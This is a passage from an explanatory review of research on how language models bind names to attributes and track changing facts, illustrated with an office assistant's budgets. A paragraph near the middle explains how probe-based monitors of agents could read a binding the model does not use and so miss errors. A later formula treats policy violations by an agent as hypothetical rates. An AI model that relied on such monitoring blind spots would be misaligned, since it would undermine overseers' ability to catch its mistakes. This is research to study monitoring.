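| Mechanism | What the copied activity specifies | What it finds in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None, if the copy has no effect | – | Tim loves tea | tea |

Models need reflexive retrieval because attention can only draw on earlier tokens. Suppose the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is who loves tea. When the model processed "Tim", the word "tea" had not yet appeared, so it could not record at "Tim" that he loves tea. It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" when it reaches "tea". To answer the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

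The copied activity might contain the answer "pie" itself and not a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The model didn't answer "cod", which fits a pointer with nothing to point to. It did answer "cod" when they copied activity from one layer later, after the model had fetched its answer, so it was able to name a food that wasn't in the original text.

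#### How the three mechanisms share the work

With twenty groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the positional mechanism determined only about 20% of answers. Lexical and reflexive retrieval determined many of the others, and most of the rest came from groups near the copied position. The model seems to represent middle positions only roughly, such as "around the ninth group", and to need the name or the pointer to select the right group.

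The model relies mainly on the name when the wanted item comes last in its group, mainly on the pointer when it comes first, and on both when it is in between. For example, if the assistant's notes read "Ben may order equipment up to £600", the model would mostly use the name to find Ben's limit, but mostly use the pointer to find who has a limit of £600.

The 20% figure comes from tests in which the researchers deliberately set the three mechanisms against each other, so it is not an accuracy rate. In normal use, all three lead to the same group. When the researchers made position agree with whichever of the other two was stronger, the model consistently gave the answer that both supported. Imprecise position information therefore does no harm as long as the name or pointer works.

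Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. One task presents its facts as Python dictionaries, which are close to what an agent gets back from a tool. The pattern held when the wording varied from group to group.

They then wrote a formula to predict the model's answer. It gives each group *i* a score, and a higher score means a more likely answer:

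score(i) = position term + name term + pointer term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the group that the position mechanism points to, and is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The name term adds a fixed amount only to the group with the right name, and the pointer term does the same for the group with the pointer's target. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2b's answers on a task about musicians, using 150 patching runs for each of the 8,000 ways the three mechanisms can point to twenty groups.

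The formula's predictions agreed with the model's by 95%. This score measures how closely two whole sets of probabilities match, not how many answers the formula predicted correctly. A formula that rates all twenty groups equally scores about 50%. The older account, in which position alone forms a single sharp peak, did worse than that, at 44%. Removing the position term from the full formula lowered the score to 67%, so position matters even though it is vague. The researchers repeated the fit on one other task and one other model, Qwen2.5-7b, and got scores between 92% and 95%.

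The weakness in the middle comes mainly from the number of groups, not the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of the list of twenty, the results stayed close to those without padding. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the model relied less on names, and it almost stopped using position for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

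The two mechanisms should produce different swap errors. If the assistant relied on an imprecise position, the budget it wrongly attributes to Ben should belong to someone listed next to him. If it matched the wrong name, the budget should belong to someone with a similar name, wherever that person is in the list. Shuffling the list and asking again would distinguish the two, and this requires no access to the model's internals.

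### Two people at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that the activity at a single token can hold facts about two people at once, whereas each label or position described so far belongs to a single group. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,000 texts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of fifteen traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it.

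To find where the model keeps each character's traits, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's activations. An ordinary probe assumes that the model always encodes a trait such as "patient" in the same way. Their probe contained four classifiers, called slots, and learned which slots to rely on for each character at each place in the text. It read the activations at the end of every sentence and predicted the traits of all the characters described up to then.

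The probe almost always identified the trait of the character being described, and it also did well on the character before. Accuracy dropped for characters further back, except for the first one, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. The probe used one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. The two slots had almost nothing in common, so the pattern for "this character is patient" does not resemble the pattern for "the previous character is patient". Using two slots instead of one raised the probe's overall accuracy from 30% to 47%, and using four raised it to 56%.

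If the activity at Carla's entry also contains Ben's budget, a question about Carla might bring up Ben's £600. This could be a source of swap errors. Bogdan and Lindsey used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test what the model uses each slot for. In these lists, the activity at Bob's sentence holds information about Alice in the slot for the previous character.

| Question | Does changing the information about Alice in Bob's sentence affect the answer? |
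|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | yes |
| Do any neighbours in the list have opposite traits? | yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | virtually no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | no |

For the last two questions, the model relied on Alice's own sentence, and changing the activity there changed the answer. So Qwen3-32B uses its copy of the previous character to compare neighbours or recall their order, but not to look up a fact about one person. The copy is probably harmless when someone asks an office assistant for a budget, but it could matter for other ordinary questions, such as whether two neighbouring requests conflict.

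#### User and assistant turns

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probe on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and again found slots for the current and previous characters. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier. It held the assistant's characters during the assistant's turns and the user's characters during the user's turns. The model seems to record who said something relative to the current speaker, and it had no fixed slot for things the user said.

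The user's characters stayed readable somewhat longer than the assistant's. When the user or the assistant described themselves in the first person, the model stored the description the same way it stored an invented character's. Two larger models gave these self-descriptions no special treatment either. The additional slots in conversations varied between model families, and Bogdan and Lindsey call this structure fragile.

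These conversations had one user, so they don't show how a model separates Ana's statements from Ben's when both are in the user role. But they give some reason to doubt that the model relies much on role labels to track who said what. If it has no lasting slot even for the user, it probably keeps Ana and Ben apart by the names in the text, using the same mechanisms that link Ann to her ale.

### Why "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" is hard

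Some sentences force a model to record two bindings in the same place. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." When the model processes "Alice prepares", it hasn't reached "food", and it can't go back and add the word later. The earliest place it can record what Alice prepares is "food", which is also where it has to record what Bob consumes.

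In 400 prompts of this kind, models had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" with a single word. Either "food" or "drinks" would fit, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B scored barely above that, and much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, often got it wrong. Even a score of 75% wouldn't show that a model had understood the sentences, because a model that recorded only one person's link to each word would get half of the questions right and guess the rest, getting about half of those right.

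Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can record one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". These comparisons suggest that models struggle when they have to record both bindings at one token. But the difficult sentences are also unusual English. A model may have seen so few of them in training that it misreads the grammar, and neither comparison rules that out.

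Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models from Anthropic and Google, were the most consistently correct. Bogdan and Lindsey could see only these models' answers, so they don't know how the models did it. The models may compress each person and verb into one pattern, such as "prepared by Alice", and store both patterns at "food". They may have slots that they can use more freely than Qwen3-32B can. Or they may avoid the problem by storing one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

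Office messages contain sentences like "Ana requested and Carla approved the train." An assistant that mixed up the two roles would record the wrong person as the approver. Whoever writes the assistant's notes can avoid this risk by giving each fact its own sentence.

### From short texts to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, artificial texts in which every name is different and normally appears once before the question. In a real conversation, Ben might write five messages, Carla might mention him in two more, and his budget might be the same as Ana's. It is unclear what his place in the order would then be. The 2026 study by Dai and colleagues partly answers this. When they shuffled a person's attributes in later sentences, the grid still largely followed the order in which the text had first introduced them. But they didn't examine how a model assigns places when someone's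 role changes during a text. In a collection of real documents, they found the grid only in passages that resembled the ones they had used to locate it.

The experiments that change a model's activations also require open models, and most of the ones studied here have fewer than 100 billion parameters. The basic pattern held across model families and sizes, which is a good reason to expect something similar in commercial models. But on the sentences about food, the strongest closed models succeeded and the open ones failed, so a limit found in Qwen3-32B may not exist in the model behind a current assistant.

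A probe may also read a binding from a model's activations that the model does not use, which matters for proposals to monitor agents with probes. Dai and colleagues used the grid to read which of two people a text described as female, for example a chief executive or a nurse. Their readings were correct about 94% of the time even when the text went against the stereotype. A monitor like this could catch an agent that has attached a fact to the wrong person. But Qwen3-32B held Alice's trait in Bob's sentence, where a probe could read it, and did not use it when asked who was tall. A monitor could similarly find "Ben, £600" in the activations and report no error while the model took its answer from somewhere else. Patching would show which activations the model was using, but it requires running the model again for each test.

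Finally, the model has to answer immediately in these experiments, whereas agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model can restate a difficult sentence as several simple ones, which gives each binding its own place in the text. It can also write "Ben's limit is £600" just before placing the order, so it doesn't have to search the middle of a long list. Such a note helps only if the first lookup was right. If the agent mistakenly writes "Ben's limit is £900", it can retrieve that figure correctly at every later step and still approve an order above Ben's actual limit.

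## How many pairings a model can recall, and what disrupts them

The experiments on labels and positions show how a model finds Ben's budget among several others, but not how many budgets it can keep apart. Binding capacity is the number of simultaneous bindings at which recall falls to a stated level. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured it for open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The results range from 3 pairs to at least 24, and a given model's result depends heavily on the test used.

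### Adding pairs until recall fails

Each of their tests is a short text with three parts:

1. A list gives each of K entities one obligation, in the form "entity: obligation". Every obligation is a single token.
2. A block of D tokens of unrelated filler follows. D can be zero.
3. The text ends with "The task for" one of the entities, picked at random, and the model has to supply the obligation.

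The answer counts as correct if the model gives the right obligation a higher score than any other in the pool. A blind guess from the whole pool is right 4% of the time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha summarise the results with two numbers. The simpler one, k\*, is the smallest K they tested at which recall drops below the midpoint between the model's recall with one pair and the 4% it would get by guessing. If a model gets 96% with a single pair, the midpoint is 50%. The other number, K50, comes from a smooth curve fitted to recall at many values of K. They first rescale recall so that it runs from 1 (as good as with a single pair) to 0 (guessing):

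r(K) = (recall with K pairs − 0.04) / (recall with one pair − 0.04)

K50 is the number of pairs at which the fitted curve crosses one half.

Values of k\* for 29 models range from 3 to 24. The test allowed at most 24 pairs, so the three models that reached that limit may be able to handle more. A thirtieth model, Pythia-70M, was left out because it was right only 7% of the time even with one pair.

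For K50 they tested 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters on lists of up to 64 pairs. One model did too well for its K50 to be measurable. For the other 11, capacity grew with the number of parameters, N:

K50 = c × N^0.82

Doubling a model's size therefore raises its K50 by about 77%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale). The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.25, and the 11 models come from only four families.

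The broader set of models doesn't show such a steady effect of size. In the Pythia family, k\* was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 to 10 and then to at least 24, but fell to 16 in the largest model tested. The year of the training recipe seemed to matter more, since the median k\* was 3 for recipes from before 2023 and 16 for later ones. But newer models differ from older ones in data, architecture and much else. On the K50 curves, the recipe made no detectable difference once Ravulapalli and Chadha allowed for size, though only three of those models were modern.

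The two tests can also give different results for the same model. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, has a k\* of 10 and a K50 of 38. The GPT-2 models have a k\* of 3, but in the newer test they couldn't reliably recall even one pair.

A k\* of 3 may not show much binding. Suppose a model can recall which obligations are in the list but not whose they are, so it picks one at random. It will be right every time with one pair, half the time with two and a third of the time with three. Its recall would cross the midpoint at two or three pairs, as the typical older model's did.

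Ravulapalli and Chadha measured no frontier model, and nobody seems to have published the same kind of curve for one. Extending the formula from 3 billion to 300 billion parameters would multiply K50 by about 44, but the flat scores of the Pythia models are a good reason to distrust that estimate. The closest test of frontier models is probably *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, which gave 15 of them sequences of digits. The models repeated the digits almost perfectly in the original order, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse them. Strong models can therefore fail to rearrange a list they can reproduce, but the test didn't measure how many names and budgets they could match.

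Lists with more items also contain more text, and Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't fully separate the two effects. The padding test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests that the number of items matters more, but it measured how models looked up an item, not how often they answered correctly.

### What 256 tokens of filler do

Ravulapalli and Chadha also put up to 256 tokens of unrelated text, roughly 200 English words, between the list and the question. With eight pairs and no filler, the eight models recalled between 27% and 96% of the obligations. With 256 tokens of filler, they recalled between 10% and 31%. Picking at random from the eight obligations would give 12.5%, so some of these models were close to guessing. The filler didn't consistently affect models with higher capacity less.

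Whether filler reduces a model's capacity (K50) depends on the baseline. Suppose a model recalls a single pair 96% of the time without filler and 76% of the time with it. The model reaches capacity when recall falls to 50% if the baseline is 96%, or to 40% if the baseline is 76%. Across the models, filler reduced K50 to about 54% of its original value when measured against the baseline without filler, but only to about 96% when measured against the baseline with filler.

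The difference suggests that filler mainly made it harder to recall even a single pair, and didn't make recall fall much faster as pairs were added. Single-pair recall fell by a median of 14 percentage points, but the drop was 2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 54 for Pythia-410M. Ravulapalli and Chadha say their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

In the office, the messages about trains and caterers are the filler, and they could make it harder for a weak model to retrieve Ben's limit. A current assistant would normally have no trouble with 200 words, and we can't tell from these tests how much text would cause a similar loss.

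### Getting all twelve right

An agent often needs several facts to be right at once. The office table has twelve bindings, and a test that asks about one cell at random measures only their average reliability. Ravulapalli and Chadha give limits on the probability that a model gets every binding right. If *p*ⱼ is the probability of recalling binding *j* correctly, then

1 − sum of all (1 − *p*ⱼ) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ smallest *p*ⱼ

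If an assistant recalls each of n bindings with probability p, the probability that it recalls all of them is between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. For a table of twelve bindings, each recalled 99% of the time, the probability of getting the whole table right is between 1 − 12 × 0.01 = 0.88, if no two errors ever happen together, and 0.99, if all twelve always do. If the errors are independent, it is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886, very close to the worst case.

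Swap errors probably aren't independent, because when the assistant exchanges Ben's budget with Carla's, it gets two cells wrong at once. With 99% recall, the table has an average of 0.12 wrong cells. If every error were a symmetric swap, that would be an average of 0.06 swaps per table, so the assistant would get the whole table right at least 94% of the time. It would still answer a question about one random cell correctly 99% of the time, so a tester who wants to know how often the whole table is right has to ask about every cell in the same run.

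If a model recalls each of the table's twelve bindings with an accuracy of at least 1 − 0.01/12, or about 99.92%, the table will contain an error no more than 1% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors. That is one error in 1,200 questions, and a tester would need many thousands of questions to confirm it. Binding capacity is a very poor guide to this kind of reliability. At its K50, a model with near-perfect single-pair recall answers about half the questions correctly. If its K50 were twelve and its errors were independent, it would get all twelve right about once in 4,000 attempts.

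#### Violations with the right facts in hand

Even perfect recall wouldn't prevent every unauthorised order. Ravulapalli and Chadha divide violations of a policy into those that happen when the model has retrieved every binding it needs and those that happen when it hasn't:

P(violation) = *r* × *e*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *e*₀

In this formula, *r* is the probability of correct retrieval, *e*₁ is the violation rate when retrieval succeeds and *e*₀ is the rate when it fails. Suppose the assistant retrieves all the relevant budgets and permissions for 95% of orders. It still breaks a rule in 2% of those orders, for instance by following Ben's message about urgency over Carla's instruction. It breaks a rule in 40% of the other orders. The overall violation rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 3.9%. Perfect retrieval would lower it to 2% if *e*₁ stayed the same.

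With the formula's other rates held fixed, better retrieval reduces violations only if *e*₁ is smaller than *e*₀, but a change that improves retrieval might also alter either rate. Ravulapalli and Chadha's task has no rules to break and no one in charge, so it can't be used to measure any of these numbers. A tester could measure them by recording what the agent retrieved separately from what it did.

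### Lost, or present but unused

When a model fails to give Ben's budget, it may never have formed a usable link between Ben and £600, or it may have the link and fail to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that no recall curve, however complete, can distinguish these cases. Suppose the model retains a pair with probability *s*, gains access to a retained pair with probability *a*, and otherwise guesses with success rate *b*. Then

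recall = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* × *a*

Recall depends only on the product of *s* and *a*. If the product is 0.6, the model may have stored 60% of the pairs and retrieved all of those, stored every pair and retrieved 60%, or stored 80% and retrieved three quarters of those. Distinguishing these cases requires looking inside the model.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) uses a related task called N-back, which psychologists use to test people's memory. The model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, so it must link letters to places. Some letters are lures, which match at the wrong distance. In a 2-back test on the letters R, T, K, R, the last R is a lure because it matches the letter three places back instead of two.

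The 15 open models in the study, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, did much worse as N increased. Their median sensitivity, where zero is chance, fell from 2.57 at one back to 0.52 at six back. At two back, they wrongly accepted 79% of lures (letters that matched one place away from the correct distance), but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

Gong found that when a model missed a real match, its attention had usually landed on the correct letter rather than a neighbour. The parts of the model that mattered most for the task attended to the wrong place in only 16% of misses in the two-back task, and in 7% to 8% in the three- and four-back tasks.

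When a lure caused an error, the model's attention had usually gone to the lure, as one would expect if it was searching for the current letter. But the models also encoded that the matching letter was in the wrong position, and this information barely affected their answers. In the two-back task, a probe correctly identified 95% of the lures that had caused errors.

Gong then changed the activations to test what caused the errors. Sharpening the attention of the most important parts increased sensitivity by a median of 0.05. Halving the information about which letters the other places contained increased it by a median of 0.60, and helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same amount of unrelated information had no effect. When the competing letters were suppressed, the largest model did better at three back than it normally did at two back.

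This is good evidence that these models lost accuracy through interference at the point of use, not because the right letter was missing. The intervention isn't a ready fix, because it requires knowing the right letter in advance. N-back also has no names, which models rely on heavily when they look up someone's attribute in a long list. The same test on pairings of people and budgets might well show a different mix of causes.

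Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, later retitled *In-context superposition*. A two-layer transformer can learn to solve their N-back task perfectly, but large pretrained models fail at it, and their errors are biased towards recent items. Xiong and colleagues found that these models store several items in overlapping patterns and must suppress the irrelevant ones to read out the right one. They also improved performance by suppressing some of the information about letters. When Gong reran that intervention, which removes a single direction from the activations, median sensitivity rose by 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from the broader suppression.

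In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, a pair's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, and overlap between the entities' patterns added almost nothing to that prediction. When the model gave another entity's obligation, that obligation belonged to a neighbour or to the entity with the most similar pattern no more often than expected by chance. These errors don't quite fit the idea that a model picks a neighbour or a similar name. The filler before the question may explain part of the difference from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results.

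### Values that have been replaced

In the tests so far, each fact stays the same. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied what happens when each new value replaces an older one. If finance changes Ben's budget ten times, only the last figure is current, but the earlier ones are still in the context window. When old information makes newer information harder to recall, psychologists call it proactive interference.

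Wang and Sun's texts had 46 keys, which were categories such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values, all words from that category, for a total of 18,400 pairs at the longest setting. The updates to different keys were shuffled together, and the model then had to give the last value of every key. The tests ended in May 2025 and covered models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

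Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled, so going from 3 updates to 6 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Medium-sized and large models both started at 100%. At 400 updates, the large models still did fairly well, but all except one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero.

The wrong answers also changed as updates accumulated:

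- With few updates, the models usually gave a value from just before the correct one.
- With more updates, they often gave much older values.
- With the most updates, they increasingly gave words that were nowhere in the text, while many of the remaining errors came from the first few updates.

Most of these errors are outdated values for the right key, not swaps between keys. The design makes swaps unlikely, since a model that had lost every binding could still guess that "dune" is a landform and "hammer" a tool. But a £600 budget could belong to anyone in the office, so an assistant with a similar history of changes might mix up both the people and the dates.

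#### Is it just the length of the text?

More updates make a longer text, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with the length held constant. They gave every text 46 keys, with 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, got almost everything right when asked for two keys but less than 5% when asked for all 46, a drop that text length can't explain.

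But it is odd to call the cause interference from old values, because those were the same in both cases. The model also had to track more keys, which the instructions named at the start, and write a longer answer, either of which could have lowered its accuracy. Based on this experiment, an agent may do better reporting on two people than on 46, even if everyone's records are in its context.

Longer values also reduced recall. When Wang and Sun joined several words into one value, such as "AppleOrangeBanana", every model fell below 40% with ten words and nearly all came close to zero with forty. They argue that more updates, more keys and longer values all draw on one limited capacity. The similar curves are consistent with that, but separate difficulties can also produce them.

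*Transformers Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models have a single capacity. It tested 39 models on proactive interference and on its opposite, retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for old information. Proactive interference impaired every model more, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, whereas retroactive interference usually impairs people more. A model's resistance to one kind didn't predict its resistance to the other. Larger models were not better at resisting proactive interference. Wang and Sun had found that they were, although in their analysis model size and context window length together explained only 26% of the differences between models.

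#### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun inserted a sentence telling the model to forget all previous updates to a key, but accuracy at 100 updates improved by less than ten percentage points. Errors then clustered around the instruction, with models often choosing values that came just before it. Models could also correctly state that the answer was the last value and still fail to give it.

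Written reasoning didn't reliably help either. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary version, or did worse. These were early reasoning models, and many ran out of room to reason when there were more than about 100 updates. Current models may do better, especially if they can use a program to search the text.

Inserting a fake exchange worked better than any instruction. In it, a user asked for all the values and an assistant answered, and then a new request followed with the remaining updates. With this false boundary, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the boundary makes the model discount everything before it, including facts that are still true. An office assistant that used it every Monday might disregard not only last week's outdated budgets but also Carla's standing instruction that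 nobody may exceed their budget.

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes adding a small network to the model that estimates which stored entries have been replaced by later ones and reduces the attention they receive. With this addition, a test model with 793,000 parameters reached 97% accuracy with ten outdated values. The five alternatives all stayed below 18%, even with few outdated values, so the tiny model could barely do the task without the added network. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models, which handle a few updates without difficulty.

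*Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, makes proactive interference worse. An operator who tests the full model and then deploys a quantized version could therefore see more outdated answers than the tests suggested. The simplest protection for facts like budgets is to keep the current figure in an ordinary record and give the model only that figure, so the old ones never enter the context window.

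### Colours and shapes in images

Models that read images face the binding problem in its original form, which is matching colours to shapes. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this problem could explain why that year's leading models described complicated photographs well but failed at simple tasks such as counting.

In the first experiment, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to find an object among up to 50 others. They always found a green circle among red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. Both tasks used the same number of objects, but the green L shares its colour with the Ts and its shape with the red Ls, so a model can recognise it only by binding its colour to its shape.

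Campbell and colleagues also measured the risk of confusion by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which two share one feature and another two share a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The researchers asked the models to list every object in scenes containing 8 to 15 objects. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects, but the number of triplets explained the models' performance better than the number of objects alone.

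Dividing the scene into parts reduced the errors. GPT-4V identified all the features of several pairs of objects correctly 85% of the time when the pairs were in one image, and every time when each pair had its own image. An assistant that reads a screenshot of the office table could do the equivalent by cropping the picture to one row at a time.

Campbell and colleagues argue that these errors are a side effect of storing features such as colour and shape separately, which lets a model recognise new combinations. With eight colours and eight shapes, a model could instead store a pattern for each of the 64 combinations and never mix them up, but nothing it learned about red squares would then help it with red triangles. Storing colours and shapes separately takes only 16 patterns, but the model then has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

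Later studies looked for the mechanism in open models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features using indices based on each object's position in the image, much as text models use order in a list. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found the same kind of errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where objects that share a feature with the target interfere with the model's attention to it.

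So the problem persisted after the 2024 models, at least in a fairly small open model. These studies don't show how the strongest current models would do on the original scenes. Performance on these tasks already varied widely in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got almost everything right in the tests with pairs of objects, while the Gemini model from the same year identified the matching pair only 56% of the time.

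### Is this working memory?

Several of these researchers describe their results as limits on working memory, the human ability to hold a few things in mind and use them. As with people, models become less accurate as the number of items grows, and their wrong answers often come from similar or nearby items. Xiong and colleagues also found that models with better working memory scores did better on standard benchmarks, just as people with more working memory tend to do better on intelligence tests.

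The word "capacity" fits less well because it suggests that models run out of storage. The text stays in the context window throughout, and in Gong's experiment the information the models needed was still in their activations when they answered wrongly. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a fixed number of slots or a shared resource. The gradual curves for models look more like a shared resource, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the type of curve they fitted is always gradual, so it can't rule out a sharper limit.

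Training can also change an apparent limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small networks directly on their task, and one with only 5 million parameters handled about 3.7 pairs. Their formula for ordinary models would predict 0.14 pairs at that size. The gap isn't a fair measure of how much training helped, because they measured the two numbers differently and a capacity below one pair makes no sense. But this result and Xiong and colleagues' two-layer model show that a small network can learn tasks that much larger pretrained ones do badly.

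Some low scores may reflect misunderstanding of the task rather than poor memory. Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weaker models given an N-back test drift into doing an easier one. Gong checked for this and found that a different value of N fitted the answers best in 14 of 90 cases, all small models with N of four or more. Misunderstanding therefore explains only a few of the failures in Gong's study, but it could matter more in tests without such a check.

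"Binding capacity" is a safer name because it refers only to recall of pairs in a stated test. Even so, a single number can rank models wrongly for a particular job. The curve that Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted has the form

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)

where β is how steeply recall falls. Take one model with a K50 of 20 and a β of 1, and another with a K50 of 12 and a β of 1.8. The first has the higher capacity, but it drops to 90% of its single-pair performance at about 2.2 pairs, while the second gets to about 3.5. Ravulapalli and Chadha haven't confirmed such a reversal between two real models. It is plausible, though, because their measured values of β ran from 0.5 to 1.8 and the models with a higher K50 tended to have the gentler slopes. An office that needs four budgets to be right almost every time should test the model on four budgets, with as much other text in between as it will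 see in use.

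## Boxes whose contents change

When finance changes Ben's budget, the assistant needs only the latest figure, but his permissions can depend on several messages. Suppose Ben gains the right to order equipment in March and the right to book travel in April, then loses the right to order equipment in May. To work out what he may do in June, the assistant has to combine all three messages. Researchers mostly study this kind of entity tracking with objects in boxes, because it is clear what a box should contain after each change.

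### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the task. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to twelve operations, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Here is a short version with three boxes:

| Text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
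|---|---|---|---|
| Starting contents | book | apple | bell |
| Put the watch into Box 2. | book | apple, watch | bell |
| Remove the apple from Box 2. | book | watch | bell |
| Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2. | nothing | watch, book | bell |

The model sees only the starting contents and the operations, and must answer "the watch and the book".

Most boxes don't change in any one step, so a model can score well by repeating the starting contents. Kim and Schuster found this problem in a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, who used beakers of coloured liquid. Their probe identified about three quarters of the beakers' states, but in 87.6% of cases the beaker had not changed or was empty. In the remaining cases the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

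Kim and Schuster scored changed and unchanged boxes separately. GPT-3 mostly repeated the starting contents. The best GPT-3.5 model still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to a box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code, while GPT-3 had trained mainly on ordinary text. Kim and Schuster therefore suggested that training on code teaches models to track changes, since programs constantly change the values of variables.

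OpenAI disclosed little about how else these models differed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) made a cleaner comparison, testing open models against versions of them with additional training on code. The code versions did clearly better in the DeepSeek family and in Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters. Gains were small in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and additional training on mathematics didn't help consistently. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, got 64.9% of changed boxes right. The code versions also had far more training in total, so some of their advantage may not come from code.

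Much smaller models can track objects in stories. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where an object ended up. When people chose between two answers, their accuracy fell from 89% in the simplest stories to 76% in stories with three objects. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and two models with around 70 billion were nearly perfect. The small model's training data included some code, so this result doesn't show that code is unnecessary. The question is easier than Kim and Schuster's. In the published examples, the description of an object's last move always names its new location, so a model can answer from that description alone, whereas listing what a box contains usually requires information from several sentences.

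### No running record

A model could solve the box task by updating a record of every box as it reads, like the rows of the table above, or by waiting until a question names a box and then collecting the relevant facts from the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

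They trained one set of probes to predict the location of every object and another to predict only the contents of the box in the question. Both sets used the activations at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

| What the probes had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes an object is in, if any | under 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether an object is in the box the question names | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

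These scores count only objects that appear in the text. A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations hold some information about the other boxes' objects, but that information isn't sorted by box.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, because one task has eight possible answers and the other has two. In the task with two answers, "no" is also usually right, since most objects in the text are not in the queried box. The probes for the queried box found 63% of the objects it contained, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. That is still much better than the results from probes applied earlier in the text, at the box number in each operation. Those probes found only 29% of the objects in that box at that point, and 13% of the objects they placed there were correct. So the model seems to put a box's contents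 together only once it reaches the question, although the probes were linear and could have missed a record stored in a more complicated form.

Tang and colleagues found that a box's earlier contents and its final contents are readable in about the same layers, and concluded that the model combines the operations in parallel. If the model applied the operations in order after reading the question, using its early layers for the first change and later layers for the next, the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

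Other researchers have found small models that do work through changes layer by layer, after training on a task that only involves reordering. Tang and colleagues suspect that the box texts make this unnecessary because each operation names its objects. An operation such as "move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" doesn't name them, so the model must already know what is in Box 1. When Kim and Schuster included such operations, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly towards the level of informed guessing as the number of changes grew.

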